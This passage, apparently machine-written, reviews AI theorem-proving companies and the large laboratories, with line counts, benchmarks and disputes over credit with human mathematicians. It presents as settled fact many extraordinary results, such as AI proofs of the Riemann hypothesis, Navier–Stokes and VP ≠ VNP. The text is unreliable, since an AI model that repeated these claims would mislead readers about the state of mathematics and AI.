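Avigad, who is Hariharan's doctoral adviser, calls this "drive-by proving", a phrase he took from a colleague. The team feared that Math Inc. would present almost two years of human preparation, much of it by students and other early-career researchers, as a success for AI alone. It was even more worried that the company would declare the project finished. Nobody had doubted Viazovska's theorem, so Avigad considers the formalization on its own "close to worthless". The team wanted to understand the proof better and leave a library that others could use, and it feared that nobody would have a reason to clean up the code once the headline result was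 out. Part of the project was also meant to become a student's undergraduate thesis, Hariharan told Scientific American in *What happens when AI starts checking mathematicians' work*.

Poiroux replied in the same article that Math Inc. was too small to improve Gauss and work on the project at the same time. The company later tried the eight-dimensional proof as a test and had not expected a complete result. "In the excitement, we didn't fully consider the consequences," he said. His account explains the silence in the autumn, but not why the company returned to another team's project without telling them. Math Inc. then agreed to a joint announcement, credited the team and promised to help improve the code. By March, Avigad described the community as cautiously optimistic.

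Gauss built on human work to complete the eight-dimensional proof. *Progress in Formalizing Sphere Packing in Dimension 8* (Hariharan, Birkbeck and colleagues, 2026), which Poiroux co-wrote, reports that Gauss started from the existing blueprint and about 20,000 lines of Lean. It finished in five days and brought the total to 80,000 lines, which a clean-up pass cut to 60,000. In *Discussion for Autoformalization* (Hariharan, 2026), Poiroux says that Math Inc. gave Gauss no mathematical hints and did not adjust the blueprint, but Chris Birkbeck, one of the project's leaders, says that people had made all the key definitions. Perhaps the fairest measure of Gauss's contribution is the human team's estimate, reported in Math, Inc.'s *Completing the formal proof of higher-dimensional sphere packing*, that it would have needed six more months.

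The 24-dimensional case is better evidence of autonomy. Gauss started from the published paper, searched for other literature itself and produced about 120,000 lines of code in two weeks, though it could build on the code for the eight-dimensional case.

### Axiom's libraries

Axiom lists three large formalizations on its website. One covers bounded gaps between primes, the theorem that infinitely many pairs of primes lie within some fixed distance of each other. The other two are far larger than anything from Math Inc., and Harmonic does not seem to have published a formalization on that scale.

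In October 2026 Axiom released a Lean proof of the classification of finite simple groups. Axiom's *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* (2026) puts the original proof at roughly 15,000 pages, in more than 500 articles by about 100 mathematicians. Axiom's staff directed dozens of AI agents, which produced about 43.1 million lines in 24 days. People had a large share in this project too. In *The Classification of Finite Simple Groups, formalized in Lean*, Cureton, Ilin and colleagues publish the blueprint they gave the agents at the start and name 31 human contributors, including Bhavik Mehta, who had helped lead the sphere-packing project.

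Most of the errors that turned up in the published articles were small, such as misprints and dropped hypotheses. Axiom counts 34 noteworthy deviations from the published record, and the most serious concerns the Unbalanced Group Theorem. Cook (2026), in *The Unbalanced Group Theorem*, sets out the definitions:

- O(G) is the largest normal subgroup of a finite group G with an odd number of elements.
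- An involution is an element t, other than the identity, for which t² is the identity.
- The centralizer C(t) consists of all the elements of G that commute with t.
- G is unbalanced if O(C(t)) is not contained in O(G) for some involution t.

The theorem classifies the unbalanced groups, and mathematicians need it to show that no simple group is missing from the final list. Its 1986 proof relied on a false assertion. Huxiu's *AI补全人类史上最大数学证明，数学家当场泪崩* (2026) gives a counterexample, PSL₂(49), a group of two-by-two matrices over a number system with 49 elements. It also reports that Axiom worked with the group theorists Richard Lyons and Ronald Solomon on the repair, which uses a new theorem based on Solomon's 1976 work.

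A published proof of the Unbalanced Group Theorem contained a false step for 40 years, which Axiom found when it tried to formalize the proof. The theorem is true, so the classification stands. Because Axiom's work corrected a published error, it is a stronger argument for formalizing old proofs than Math Inc.'s work on sphere packing, which confirmed a result nobody doubted.

On 4 November Axiom followed this with a formalization of the Stacks Project, an online reference work on algebraic geometry of roughly 7,500 pages. Axiom's *The Stacks Project, formalized in Lean* puts the formalization at about 16 million lines and calls it the largest integrated, reusable library of formal mathematics ever built. Each Lean declaration links to the passage it formalizes. Axiom wants other people to import the library into their own proofs, whereas the classification is organized around one theorem.

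### Lines of code and their quality

Axiom is far ahead by line count. Its classification is more than 20 times as long as Mathlib, which over 600 people have built since 2017. But Axiom started from much longer sources, and its lead almost disappears when measured in lines per source page.

| Formalization | Lines of Lean | Time with AI | Source pages | Lines per page |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong prime number theorem (Math Inc.) | 25,000 | 3 weeks | — | — |
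| Sphere packing, dimension 8 (human team and Math Inc.) | 60,000 | 5 days | 25 | 2,400 |
| Sphere packing, dimension 24 (Math Inc.) | 120,000 | 2 weeks | — | — |
| Finite simple groups (Axiom) | 43.1 million | 24 days | 15,000 | 2,900 |
| Stacks Project (Axiom) | 16 million | — | 7,500 | 2,100 |

Even the last column is only a rough guide. Viazovska's 25 pages rely on a lot of theory from elsewhere, some of which the project also had to formalize, while the Stacks Project contains most of its own background.

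The same mathematics can also take very different amounts of code. Math Inc.'s sphere-packing code reached 500,000 lines before Gauss shortened it to about 200,000. Anthropic counts one of its own formalizations at 13 million lines, or 10.5 million without generated boilerplate. A large line count shows that a company can run many agents for a long time and keep their work consistent, which is an engineering achievement. But it does not measure how difficult the mathematics is, and extra lines make the code harder to maintain.

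Lean users have examined Math Inc.'s code more closely than Axiom's and found a lot of repetition. Hariharan and colleagues report that Gauss tended to repeat an argument where a person would have written a reusable lemma. It proved trivial facts such as 4 = 2 + 2 and special cases of theorems already in Mathlib, and it wrote some single proofs that were hundreds of lines long. The researchers found it easier to generate the proof than to shorten it afterwards.

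Definitions are another weak point. Birkbeck asked an AI to list the new ones in the eight-dimensional code and got 161, mostly basic. They generally lacked the supporting lemmas that let other people use a definition without working through its details. He found one with such lemmas, but Mathlib already had a more general version of it. In the earlier thread on the prime number theorem, Filippo Nuccio said he had searched the code for structures and classes, which Lean programmers use to package a concept, and found none. Another user replied that an AI will write them if told to.

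Two academic studies suggest that these habits are common to AI systems, though neither focuses on the three companies. Aryal (2026), in *Studying proof data with proof theory*, measured mainly OpenAI's proofs. He calculated how much shorter each proof could be if every repeated piece were proved once and reused. The AI-written proofs achieved 31% of the possible reduction in length, and Mathlib's achieved 73%. Among proofs that call no automated tactics, the figures were 55% and 86%.

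In *Autonomous AI Agents Systematically Diverge From Human Preferences in Proof Formalization*, Gyevnár and DeDeo (2026) replayed the histories of nine human Lean projects. At each stage they asked models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI to take the next step, and compared the results with what people had done. Of the definitions each model modified, between 59% and 92% contained a `sorry`, compared with 19% for people. People were also at least eight times as likely to delete a definition. The models mostly filled gaps, while people also reorganized existing material, which is much of the work of making a library usable.

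Some mathematicians would accept worse code to get more of it. Kevin Buzzard, who is formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem, needs a large amount of theory about elliptic curves, and human progress is slow. In *sloplib* (Buzzard, 2026), he reports that most Mathlib maintainers are "kind of horrified" at the idea of AI writing the library. He expects AI proofs to be perhaps ten times too long, but asks what exactly the problem would be.

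One problem is upkeep, because Lean and Mathlib change constantly and old proofs stop compiling. Kim Morrison, a Lean developer, argued in the prime number theorem thread that an autoformalizer must be able to repair its proofs after an upgrade to be part of the wider ecosystem. In October 2026 Morrison and Buzzard joined five other experienced Lean users in a broader warning. *How to Formalize All of Mathematics* (Avigad, Buzzard and colleagues, 2026) supports large-scale formalization if people coordinate it well, but says a rushed effort would probably do "lasting damage".

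Their essay appeared shortly before Axiom's two big releases, so it does not cover them. Axiom says it designed the Stacks library with clean abstractions and stable interfaces, which would address much of the criticism. The test will be whether mathematicians outside the company build on the library, and whether its 16 million lines still compile after later updates to Lean and Mathlib.

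## Can specialist companies keep up with the general AI laboratories?

The most famous theorems that AI has proved so far came from OpenAI and Anthropic, which build general-purpose models. Harmonic, Axiom and Math Inc. have no equally famous result that is entirely their own. Axiom can still match the laboratories at formalizing very long proofs, and Harmonic has a verification service that covers chip designs. But the usual arguments for specialist companies weakened during 2026, mainly because general models also learned to write Lean.

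### The arguments for specialists

Dahme, who invested in Math Inc., makes the fullest case for specialists. He concedes that success on contest problems gives a company little protection from rivals, because Olympiad-style proving is "increasingly reproducible" and a lead on benchmarks soon disappears. The 2025 IMO results support this point. OpenAI and Google DeepMind both reached gold-medal level with proofs in ordinary language, each solving five of the six problems, as many as Aristotle solved with formal methods.

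He puts more weight on training. Every proof that Lean accepts is a correct example for the next model to learn from, and correct examples are hard to get otherwise. Nature reports that language models used to check mathematical text still miss many errors and flag some that don't exist. A model trained to satisfy such a checker could learn the checker's mistakes.

*AIProver* (Ganesh, 2026) supports the argument. Ganesh started with Leanstral 1.5, an openly available model for writing Lean from the French company Mistral AI. He trained it on feedback from automatic verifiers, while a second process rewrote the software around the model. The share of theorems and proofs the system translated correctly within four attempts rose from 15.7% to 36.7%. The gain can't be credited to Lean alone, because the verifiers also judged whether each translation kept the original meaning.

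But the laboratories can use Lean too, since it is free. Anthropic reports that Claude often formalizes a new result while still looking for the proof, and seems to use the unfinished Lean code to test its ideas, much as it would a numerical simulation.

Dahme also counts Math Inc.'s growing private library as an advantage, and there is some evidence that a library helps. *AutoformBench* (Cabannes, 2026) tested general models on 341 theorems from 24 advanced sources. The models received the written proofs but had to build any definitions and lemmas that Lean's library lacked. They largely struggled with the same problems, and their success depended less on the branch of mathematics than on whether they could build what was missing. A company that already has those definitions and lemmas should therefore start ahead.

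Axiom may have benefited in this way. In November 2026 it announced a new route to proving the generalized Ramanujan–Petersson conjecture, a result in number theory that Pierre Deligne established in the 1970s. According to 凤凰网, Carina Hong said her team found the route using its earlier formalization of the Weil conjectures.

Still, the laboratories have managed without a private library of this kind. Anthropic's largest formal proofs build on Mathlib, which anyone can download. Axiom publishes its libraries, so its rivals can build on them too. Dahme's answer for Math Inc. is to keep the proofs secret and give customers zero-knowledge proofs, a cryptographic method that would let them confirm a guarantee without seeing the code behind it. That would protect the code from copying, but rivals could still write their own proofs of the same property.

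### How hard are long formalizations to copy?

Dahme's strongest evidence was that Math Inc.'s output from three weeks of work rose from 3,500 lines of Lean in June 2025 to 200,000 in February 2026. He called work on this scale the "hardest to copy" and wrote that Math Inc.'s peers could not run for days on such large projects.

Anthropic has since used Claude to write a complete Lean proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 11 days. The proof has 13 million lines, 65 times as many as Math Inc.'s sphere-packing code. Claude, in this case a general-purpose research model roughly comparable to Claude Fable 5.1, wrote about six billion tokens. Axiom's classification of finite simple groups is more than three times as long, although Anthropic calls its own proof the largest ever constructed in Lean.

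Anthropic's agents made some early progress on the project, then lost track of one another's work and stopped collaborating effectively. Tianyi Peng, the Anthropic researcher running the experiment, moved them to Prove2Me, a platform that he and his collaborators at Columbia University had designed. It maps which theorems depend on which, so an agent can choose its next task without remembering the whole project. It also stores statements and proofs in separate files, so that Lean has less to compile, and gives every theorem a description in ordinary language so that other agents can find it. After the move, Peng gave only occasional instructions, such as "push [the] Mazur [theorem] to be done soon."

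So even a very strong model needed good software around it, which a specialist could sell. But selling it would be difficult because Prove2Me is open to everyone. In a smaller experiment, Anthropic's researchers used Prove2Me and three personal Claude subscriptions to formalize Vinogradov's theorem in three days. The theorem states that every sufficiently large odd number is the sum of three primes.

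### The laboratories' own theorems

OpenAI began training a new internal model on 28 August 2026. By 21 September it had settled the Navier–Stokes problem and more than 100 other long-standing questions, according to OpenAI's *Advisory Group on Mathematics and Artificial Intelligence*. OpenAI's model proved that a smooth flow obeying the Navier–Stokes equations can develop a point of infinite speed.

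Anthropic's most important result is the Riemann hypothesis. It concerns the zeta function, which for s > 1 is the sum

ζ(s) = 1 + 1/2ˢ + 1/3ˢ + 1/4ˢ + …

Mathematicians extend this function to complex values of s. The hypothesis states that, apart from the well-understood zeros at −2, −4, −6 and so on, every s for which ζ(s) = 0 has real part 1/2. If true, it would put the tightest possible limit on how far the number of primes can differ from its expected value.

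In August 2026, Anthropic staff asked Claude to prove the Riemann hypothesis. It failed but found a lesser result about the zeta function, which two Anthropic mathematicians, Levent Alpöge and Ralph Furman, then examined. On 20 November, Alpöge released a full proof that he had found with Claude. Harrison Dupré (2026) reports in *Anthropic Mathematician Claims He's Solved the Riemann Hypothesis Using Claude* that the proof would fill more than 250,000 pages and that Alpöge had not yet written a conventional paper.

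Nobody could referee a 17-million-line proof by hand in a reasonable time, but Lean users checked it in about a day. The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) explains how. Dozens of people compiled the proof. Two independent tools confirmed that the theorem exactly matched the statement already in Mathlib, which experts had examined. Several proof checkers then accepted an exported copy containing only the raw proof, so any malicious code hidden in the original files could not interfere.

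This is the best support so far for the start-ups' idea that important proofs should come in a form a computer can check, but Anthropic did the work without their help.

Axiom announced its proof of the extended Riemann hypothesis nine days later. Hong's team had combined Alpöge and Claude's method with its own earlier work, and the proof covers two classes of number systems, the totally real fields and the CM fields. The first class includes the system of numbers a + b√2, and the second includes the system of numbers a + bi, where a and b are fractions and i² = −1. The first Lean version assumed three published theorems as extra axioms, and Axiom promised a version without them. The extension was impressively quick, but it depended on Anthropic publishing its proof first.

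The laboratories now compete with each other at a pace a small company would struggle to match. Just before Thanksgiving, Anthropic and OpenAI released proofs a few hours apart that VP ≠ VNP, a 1979 conjecture about which calculations are inherently slow. Quanta Magazine's *Transformation* explains that both proofs concern the permanent of a matrix. For a two-by-two matrix with rows a, b and c, d, the permanent is ad + bc, while the more familiar determinant is ad − bc. For large matrices, a computer can find the determinant quickly but, as the proofs establish, not the permanent.

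On 2 December Anthropic published Claude's solution of the invariant subspace problem. A linear operator is a rule that moves the points of a space while preserving sums and multiples. The problem is whether every bounded operator on an infinite-dimensional Hilbert space must send some smaller closed subspace, other than the zero point, into itself. Claude constructed an operator that doesn't. *GCY's audit of the claimed counterexample to the invariant subspace problem* (Go Check Yourself, 2026) reports that an outside group rebuilt the Lean proof and that it passed three separate kernels. The group also confirmed that the statement is about Hilbert spaces, not the broader class of Banach spaces, where mathematicians already knew of counterexamples.

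Not all of the laboratories' work has been checked so carefully. In November, Xena noted that nobody had yet systematically tested the Lean code in OpenAI's release of 722 papers. The start-ups could usefully check that code, though volunteers and free tools already do much of this work.

### Direct comparisons

Famous theorems are a poor way to compare systems, because each company chooses its own problems and budget. Ganesh's experiment is more useful. It tested dozens of systems on 771 theorems and proofs that had no public Lean version, and counted a translation only if it kept the original meaning. Claude Code, Anthropic's general programming agent, translated 41.9% correctly without special preparation, and OpenAI's Codex translated 34.1%. Aristotle scored below AIProver's 36.7%, and therefore below Claude Code.

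The result is bad for Harmonic, but Ganesh was testing his own system on his own benchmark, and had trained it on material from the same collection. His other finding is more favourable to specialists. With the AIProver software as an add-on, Claude Code's score rose to 79.8% and Codex's to 62.4%. Specialist knowledge made a large difference, but it helped most when added to a general laboratory's model.

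Axiom does much better on lean-eval's *Lean AI formalization leaderboard*, where it ranks first with 264 problems solved. These include the three-dimensional Kakeya conjecture, about how small a set can be if it contains a line segment in every direction. Proofs are scored only on correctness, not on whether anyone could read or reuse the code, so the ranking is not evidence against the criticisms of AI-written libraries.

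The leaderboard also doesn't show whether Axiom is better than Harmonic. Its organizer used Aristotle to help prepare the problems and typically dropped any that Aristotle could solve in a single query, so the remaining problems were partly selected for being hard for Aristotle. lean-eval describes this as a handicap for Aristotle and thanks Harmonic for a "public service". Participants also have to submit their own solutions, so a company can rank higher by spending more on computing or taking more interest in the contest.

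### Competition in software

The laboratories are also moving into the start-ups' intended market. In October 2026, Anthropic and its partner Theorem announced that Claude had written machine-checkable proofs of security properties for 123 open-source software libraries, though in some cases it first had to fix bugs. Anthropic described the work in *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale*. One proof, for a library for RISC-V chips, guarantees that single-threaded test programs built from that library cannot crash with a memory error on any input up to a set size.

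This is close to what Harmonic offers for C, though Harmonic has published far fewer examples. But Harmonic's service also covers chip designs in Verilog, and customers can run it on their own machines. This should matter to a chip maker that doesn't want to share an unreleased design. The Anthropic project dealt with code that was already public.

Many engineers may not need a specialist service. In *Claude Can (Sometimes) Prove It*, the verification firm Galois advises readers interested in formal verification to try a general coding agent on a problem they know well. It estimates that a useful subscription costs about $20 a month and the best models about $100, and expects "surprising successes (and interesting failures)" within two hours. The advice is awkward for Math Inc., since Dahme names Galois in connection with the company's early government work. Harmonic could still charge for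 reliability, because a chip maker can't tolerate the failures that an engineer experimenting for an afternoon can.

### Whose models do the start-ups use?

A start-up that rents its model from an AI laboratory depends on a competitor for its most important component. Harmonic has at least some independence because it trained the 2025 version of Aristotle itself, though it started from an existing language model.

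It is less clear whose models the other two companies use. *Numina-Lean-Agent* (2026) describes AxiomProver as an "autonomous multi-agent ensemble", meaning that several AI agents work together, but this leaves open who made the models. Math Inc. does not seem to have named the model behind Gauss.

Developers who rent a general model can improve their system without training a model themselves. Numina-Lean-Agent, for example, is a version of Claude Code with extra tools for searching Lean's libraries, drafting informal proofs and discussing ideas with another model. Its developers can improve it by switching to a better general model. A company that trains its own model has to pay for each improvement, and the next general release may still be better.

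In November 2026, a research system from another start-up, Physical Superintelligence, proved the Aaronson–Ambainis conjecture on the third day of a run. Roughly, the theorem means that, for most random inputs, a quantum computer can't answer a yes-or-no question with exponentially fewer looks at the data than an ordinary computer needs. The Quantum Insider reported the result in *AI-Assisted Proof Settles Longstanding Question About Quantum Speedups*. The system ran on an Anthropic model that is not available to the public. Anthropic can therefore decide whether Physical Superintelligence keeps its access and whether rivals get access too, and it can use the same model to work on the same problems.

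### Recruiting mathematicians

The companies also compete for people who know which problems are worth solving. Axiom's best-known recruit, Ken Ono, designs problems that require new mathematical ideas, sets benchmarks for AxiomProver and helps guide how Axiom's models are developed, according to Khanh Linh's *Legendary US mathematician Ken Ono* (2026). He still supervises students at the University of Virginia remotely, and told people who regretted his departure that he expected to spend "even more time doing mathematics".

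The laboratories recruit from the same universities as the start-ups. Mark Sellke took leave from an academic post to work for OpenAI, where he and the mathematician Mehtaab Sawhney used ChatGPT to find forgotten solutions to nine Erdős problems, as Scientific American reports. Alpöge came to Anthropic from Harvard. A start-up can offer a mathematician shares and more influence over the company's direction, as Axiom has done with Ono. But someone who mainly wants to solve famous problems may prefer a laboratory with a stronger unreleased model and more computers.

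### Mathematicians' goodwill

Both kinds of company have upset mathematicians, whose approval they want. OpenAI announced its Navier–Stokes proof 12 hours after Tristan Buckmaster of New York University announced that he and Alpöge had used AI to solve several closely related problems. Quanta Magazine reports that both teams relied heavily on earlier work by Diego Córdoba. According to Scientific American, Buckmaster alleged that OpenAI took up the problem after learning which method he and Alpöge were using, and OpenAI denied this.

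The anger became more organized before the Caltech Mathathon, an event planned for 30 October 2026 at which participants would have forty hours to try to solve open problems by prompting language models. Anthropic and OpenAI were to provide $2 million in AI credits. The *Open Letter about the Mathathon* asked Caltech to suspend the event. Its signatories include many doctoral students and Peter Scholze, a Fields medallist and director at the Max Planck Institute for Mathematics in Bonn.

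They accuse AI companies of using mathematics as advertising, taking results from people who are close to finishing them, and leaving others to check and explain the proofs without pay. They also worry that students could damage their reputations by taking part, and that research will become unaffordable if every mathematician needs $20,000 in credits to prove a theorem.

The letter names only Anthropic and OpenAI, but some of its complaints also apply to the start-ups. Math Inc. finished the sphere-packing proof while a human team was still working on it, which is what the signatories mean by scooping people "at the last mile". Harmonic left outside mathematicians to work out that Aristotle had solved an easier version of Erdős problem 124. The complaint about bypassing peer review applies less to Axiom, because journals have accepted papers based on its proofs and it worked with experts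 to repair the error in the classification. However, it announced its extension of the Riemann hypothesis before releasing a paper.

The laboratories have partial answers. OpenAI set up an independent advisory group in September to guide how it reviews and communicates new results. That could improve its announcements, but it wouldn't stop the company from racing a human team to a proof. Anthropic offers researchers free and discounted access, and its three-subscription experiment suggests that some serious formalization already costs far less than the letter's figure. Machine-checked proofs also make results easier to verify, although somebody still has to read the definitions and explain the ideas.

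Within weeks of the letter, Claude had helped to prove the Riemann hypothesis, which undermines the signatories' claim that it is "empirically dubious" that AI can solve conjectures faster than people. Their complaint about understanding is harder to dismiss. Terence Tao expects teams of people and AI to study thousands of problems at once, but he has called the large technology companies' proofs "toxic waste" because they bring so little understanding, according to a summary on the news site AIAIAI.FYI.

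This gives the start-ups an opening, if they can work with mathematicians better than the laboratories do. Dahme writes that Math Inc. is the only company Tao works with. If that is right, Math Inc. has an advantage that doesn't depend on having the strongest model. But Scientific American found that mathematicians' response to the company's best-known result was muted, partly because of how the company had gone about it.
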